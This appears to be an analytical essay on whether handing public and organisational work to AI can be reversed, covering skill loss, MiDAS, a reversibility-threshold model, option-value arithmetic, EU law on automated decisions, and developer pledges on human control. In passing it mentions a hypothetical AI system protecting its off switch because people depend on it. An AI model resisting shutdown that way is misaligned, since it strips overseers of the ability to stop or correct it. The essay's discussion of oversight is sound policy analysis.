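People can relearn a skill if somebody is left to teach it, as the US Navy found when it brought back navigation by the stars. Keeping a few practitioners and good written records therefore takes much less work than reconstructing a skill later. Organisations also have skills of their own, which retraining individuals may not restore. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, expect that once AI becomes central to an organisation's work, managers will cut staff, procedures for unusual cases will fall out of use, and other software will come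 to depend on data supplied by a machine. A hospital that wanted to return to human scheduling might then lack a working system for its clerks to use, even if it had plenty of capable ones.

Rebuilding infrastructure takes money, time and a site. A bank can sell a branch in a few weeks but may need two years to open another. In some British towns, several banks now share one counter, which costs less than rebuilding a whole network later. But a restored service also needs other people to cooperate, which is why Sweden's law on withdrawing cash brought back only part of what cash users had lost.

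Parliaments can repeal laws, and the parties to a contract can renegotiate it or wait for it to end. A rule is harder to reverse once it is part of the software. Dedyaev (2026), in *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, notes that a welfare officer could once soften a rule for a particular family, but softening a coded rule means redesigning the software. His main example is MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment benefit fraud, which falsely accused tens of thousands of people. Officials introduced it with a single administrative decision, but reversing it took nine years and a $20 million settlement. Even then, the state did not return to a system designed mainly to support claimants.

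Dedyaev compares this process to a ratchet. Officials can count the money they save by catching fraud and report it before the next budget, but they can't easily count the hardship that a generous system prevents. Routine political pressure therefore pushes a system towards control, and only a court, a legislative ban or a public scandal is likely to push it back. He chose his six American cases to trace how such changes happen, so they don't show how common the ratchet is. One of them, Los Angeles County's system for preventing homelessness, is a counterexample. The county deliberately bears the cost of the system's errors, and preliminary assessments suggest that the system has substantially reduced homelessness.

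Nobody can order people to want an option again, but a government can let them try it, for instance by running a staffed counter for a year with short queues and convenient hours. By Jon Elster's test, their choices would then show whether they had merely adapted to losing it. The test is less informative for young people who have never used a counter, because they have no earlier preference to recover.

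Concentrated power is the hardest obstacle, because those who could remove it are often those who gain from it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* partly attributes the later stage of Collingridge's dilemma to interest groups that grow up around a technology and obstruct attempts to control it. The remedy has to come from people who don't depend on these groups, such as independent judges, voters or competitors. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that people lose bargaining power as AI replaces their work, this remedy will weaken the longer people wait.

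A single remaining obstacle can prevent a reversal. Suppose a council wants to go back to having human assessors decide who gets housing help. It needs trained staff, an office, a way out of its software contract, residents who will use the service, and a majority that will vote for the change. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of working out, the chance that all five do is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

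### The reversibility threshold

In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which institutions can't rebuild people's abilities through their normal processes. Rebuilding would still be possible in principle, but it would take so much money over so many years that a sensible institution would spend the money on better AI instead. The threshold therefore depends on how fast AI improves, how much people have already delegated, and where in an institution they have lost their abilities.

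The paper models people's capacity to contest and change an AI system's recommendations, C. Each year, this capacity becomes

C × (1 − 0.08D − 0.09),

where D is the share of decisions that people delegate. The 0.09 applies only in years when they don't use their capacity at all. If people delegate everything and never practise, they lose 17 per cent of their remaining capacity every year, which adds up to about 94 per cent after 15 years. Sahoo puts the threshold at 15 to 20 years with these rates, and at anywhere from 8 to 50 years with others. In his simulations, appeal procedures and similar safeguards delay it but don't prevent it.

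The equation can't test whether the loss is permanent, because it lets capacity fall or stay the same but never rise. Even Park and colleagues' model of skill, which also predicts a collapse, lets people learn again. Sahoo's historical evidence is weak too. He reports that American federal spending on prevention and long-term planning fell by 39 per cent between 2007 and 2024, but AI can have caused little of that, and lower spending doesn't show that the government lost the ability to do this work. He also describes the 2007 sum of $150 billion as about 86 per cent of federal spending, though the government spent more than $2.7 trillion that year. The useful part of his proposal is that a loss can become permanent because going back never seems worth the money.

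Sahoo also warns that appeal procedures could make matters worse through what he calls "legitimacy laundering". An institution sets up a register of complaints, and auditors appear to review each one. People then trust the institution more, so it can delegate more decisions to AI. They don't notice that the auditors are AI systems too, or that almost no complaint succeeds.

This is a hypothesis about the future, but research on existing safeguards gives it some support. Dedyaev cites Ben Green's survey of 41 policies that required human oversight of government algorithms. Green found that such oversight often gave people no meaningful control, and that reviewers could lend authority to the software's decisions without correcting them.

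*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) sets conditions for an appeal process that is not just for show. The company that made the decision must not be able to choose which cases the reviewers hear. The reviewers must have guaranteed access to the full record, and their rulings must lead visibly to remedies and changes in policy. Robodebt's tribunal met only some of these conditions, because it was independent but its ruling did not change the department's policy.

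AI could also make appeals easier to use. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests that a system that explains an official decision could also tell claimants how to appeal and what further evidence would help, which would mainly benefit people who can't afford a lawyer. But more appeals would not help much if reviewers still had no time or authority to change decisions.

### The value of keeping a choice open

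In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed why it can be worth delaying an irreversible decision. Their example was whether to develop a wilderness whose future value was uncertain. A planner who waits may learn what the wilderness is worth, but one who has already built can't act on that knowledge, so waiting can be the better choice even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. The OECD calls the value of the information gained by delay "quasi-option value", which it says requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

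Suppose automating a service would immediately give a government 10 units of benefit, measured on the same scale as harm. Later, the change is equally likely to bring another 20 units of benefit or 40 units of harm. The government can automate now or wait until it knows which outcome to expect.

| Choice | Calculation | Average worth |
|---|---|---|
| Automate now, with no way back | 10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 40 | 0 |
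| Wait, and automate only if the change is good | ½ × 20 + ½ × 0 | 10 |
| Automate now, and undo it for 5 if it is bad | 10 + ½ × 20 − ½ × 5 | 17.5 |

If the government cannot undo automation, it should wait, giving up the immediate 10 to avoid the bad outcome. If it can undo automation for 5, it should automate at once, because it gets the immediate gain and can still escape most of the harm. Reversibility can therefore be a reason to adopt AI sooner. In this example, reversible adoption is better than waiting by 7.5, so someone who wants governments to use AI quickly should be willing to give up as much as 7.5 to keep adoption reversible.

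The result depends on how much it costs to reverse the change. If reversal cost 20, automating now would be worth 10, the same as waiting. If it cost 40, reversal would be as bad as living with the harm, so the government would gain nothing from having the option. A cost that started at 5 and doubled every year would reach 40 after three years. The change would then be irreversible in practice, although officials could still pay to undo it. This is close to what Sahoo means by a threshold.

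Arrow and Fisher assumed that the planner would learn the truth with time, whether or not anyone built anything. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". This assumption is doubtful for AI, since people find out how a service works without human staff mainly by running it that way. A country can wait and watch its neighbours, but if every country waits, none learns much.

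The government could run a trial instead of waiting to learn whether automation is good. Suppose it permanently automates a tenth of its offices, and the results show whether automation is good for the rest. It gains 1 at once, then 20 in total if the change is good, or loses 4 if it is bad. With even odds, the trial is worth 1 + 10 − 2 = 9 on average, nearly as much as waiting for knowledge that would arrive without a trial. However, a small trial would miss harms that appear only when almost everyone uses a system, such as landlords refusing any other form of payment.

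### Legal rights and duties

Several existing laws could help people keep or recover options, although most were written for other purposes. European law is a useful test because it goes further than most.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. The right does not cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still contest the decision and demand that a human step in. A company might try to avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

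The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise among the member states that seemed to drop this change. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026 but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. The original Article 22 therefore remained law at that point.

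The EU's AI Act is broader but had less force in late 2026. According to the World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026), Article 14 requires that a designated person be able to oversee, question and override a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include many that employers, schools, lenders and police use to make decisions about people. The app that assigns the courier's deliveries and rates her work would probably be one.

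These rules were due to apply to most such systems from 2 August 2026. An amendment postponing them came into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national supervision, which had made compliance harder than expected. It also weakens a duty that affects people's ability to oversee AI. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, but now have to take measures to support that understanding.

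Even when Article 14 applies, it may not guarantee much. Goldenfein (2026) argues in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* that it is unclear what lawmakers expect human overseers to achieve, and that the benefits of oversight are hard to show. Shu and Wei suggest a stricter test, by which a person who approves a machine's proposals under time pressure, with little information and no good alternative, is in charge only in name. Malaysia's proposed right to human review would partly meet this concern, because the reviewer would need the authority and competence to overrule the system.

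Human review also leaves the courier dependent on the app, and it does nothing for someone who wants to avoid an AI system altogether. A right to non-digital access would help that person more. Such rights exist in a few places. The Swiss canton of Geneva added a right to an offline life to its constitution in 2023. In 2022 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, ruled that the government could make foreigners apply online for residence permits only if it helped those who struggled and offered another route to anyone who still could not apply. EU law requires member states to offer digital identity wallets and protects people who choose not to use one from losing access to services. But it guarantees them only other means of identification, which may also be digital.

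Data portability makes it easier to switch providers. Under Article 20 of the GDPR, people can obtain the personal data they have given a company in a format that another company's software can read, if the company processes it under a contract or with their consent. This right could help the man whose financial records no competitor could read. It doesn't generally cover what an assistant has inferred about its user, so a new assistant might have his bank statements but not know which bills he likes to dispute. The right also wouldn't help if his landlord accepted payments only through the old assistant.

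Expiry dates make laws easier to undo, because a majority must then vote to keep a law rather than to repeal it. Any parliament can set them, but the AI Act mostly relies on periodic reviews, which can end without any change. An expiry date doesn't guarantee that a power will end. The US Congress attached one to 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act in 2001, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. By contrast, many of the emergency powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act lapsed after two years. For an AI system in public service, an expiry date would be most useful if officials also had to keep the old method working until the vote, since legislators might otherwise have nothing to go back to.

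Requiring professionals to practise without AI would protect their skills directly. Regulators already test airline pilots, but neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires such practice. It is unclear how much would be enough, since reserving a fifth of tasks for unaided work prevented only a small part of the loss in Park and colleagues' simulation. A hospital could set the amount by testing its doctors each year and adding practice if their results fell.

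### What developers promise

Developers have begun making commitments about human control in documents that describe how their models should behave. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026, and *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists human agency as one of five values, alongside faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, within firm limits that OpenAI sets.

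Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* reports that the code ranks human control above a model's capability, autonomy and completion of tasks. It requires a model to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than get around the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and planned to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

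Such commitments could help. A model that accepts shutdown avoids the problem in Heitzig and Potham's paper, where a system protects its off switch because people have come to need the system. A public document also gives outsiders a standard for testing the company's models.

But these promises don't give users freedom in Philip Pettit's sense. A company that can rewrite its promises has a far milder form of the power that a benevolent master has over his slave. OpenAI dropped much of its earlier style guidance in the October revision, and didn't need its users' agreement. The change may well have been an improvement, but OpenAI could have removed human agency from the list in the same way.

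Legislators can change their minds too, as the delay to the AI Act shows, but they have to vote in public, citizens can remove them, and courts can enforce the law until it changes. Users would have comparable protection if a company wrote its promise into a contract that it could not change alone, or if users could easily move to a competitor.

If a system accepts shutdown, that also protects only the people who are allowed to order it. An employer could stop the app that manages the courier, but the courier could not. An employer who had dismissed every human dispatcher might never dare to stop the app, even though it would comply.

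### Cost, convenience and competition

A fallback is best understood as insurance, though people often object that fallbacks cost money while hardly anyone uses them. Collingridge himself accepted that flexibility is usually expensive. Suppose a network of counters costs $2 million a year, and the app that replaced it fails badly once in ten years on average. If each failure costs the public $50 million without the counters and $10 million with them, the counters save an average of $4 million a year, twice what they cost. If the app failed only once in forty years, they would save $1 million a year and not be worth keeping for that reason alone.

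Croy's point that nobody knows such odds early on remains a difficulty, and it is a good reason to keep fallbacks cheap and in regular use. A city might run a few staffed counters for people who prefer them and train other employees to open more in an emergency. The counters would be used every day, which would keep their staff in practice.

Another objection is that users want convenience and will reject anything that slows them down. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less blindly on AI if they had to make their own decision before seeing its recommendation. But they preferred and trusted the designs without this step. A company that added it to its assistant might lose customers to one that didn't.

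Most fallbacks don't take convenience away from anyone. People who pay by phone lose nothing when a shop also accepts cash, and the Swiss vote shows that people may want to keep an option they seldom use. Compulsory practice is harder to justify because it imposes on people who have chosen to delegate. It makes sense for doctors and pilots, whose patients and passengers could be harmed if they lost their skills. An adult who never wants to write another official letter harms few other people, and forcing them to practise would be the kind of interference Isaiah Berlin feared.

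Competition is a more serious objection, since companies that keep people involved may lose out to rivals that don't. Shu and Wei expect organisations under this pressure to cut human review first for routine tasks and then for less routine ones, because each cut saves a definite amount while the loss of control is hard to see.

Organisations could keep people involved at a lower cost by requiring human decisions only for actions that are very hard to reverse. Suppose a company uses AI to make 10,000 decisions a day at $1 each, and human review adds $20 per decision. Reviewing everything would raise the daily bill from $10,000 to $210,000. Reviewing only the 50 decisions hardest to undo would raise it to $11,000, a 10 per cent increase that some companies could survive. Shu and Wei propose a rule of this kind, under which AI systems would have no authority over irreversible decisions, no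 direct control of critical resources such as weapons or power supplies, and no ability to expand their own powers without outside approval.

The mathematical proof that this proposal would keep people in control largely follows from its assumptions, and the proposal includes no data on whether organisations would keep to such limits. It also does not account for gradual loss. A bank can reopen a single closed branch, so closing it would not need human approval. If the bank closes 500 branches one at a time, each decision may look reversible although the result is not. The rule would have to count closures across the whole network and require a human decision once the total reached a preset limit.

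A law that applied to every competitor would remove most of the disadvantage within one country, just as safety rules stop airlines from competing by training their pilots less. The law would not bind companies or armies in other countries. Countries that trade heavily with one another could hold imported services to the same standards, but military rivals would need an agreement that each could verify. They would have to reach it while both still had people able to do the work.
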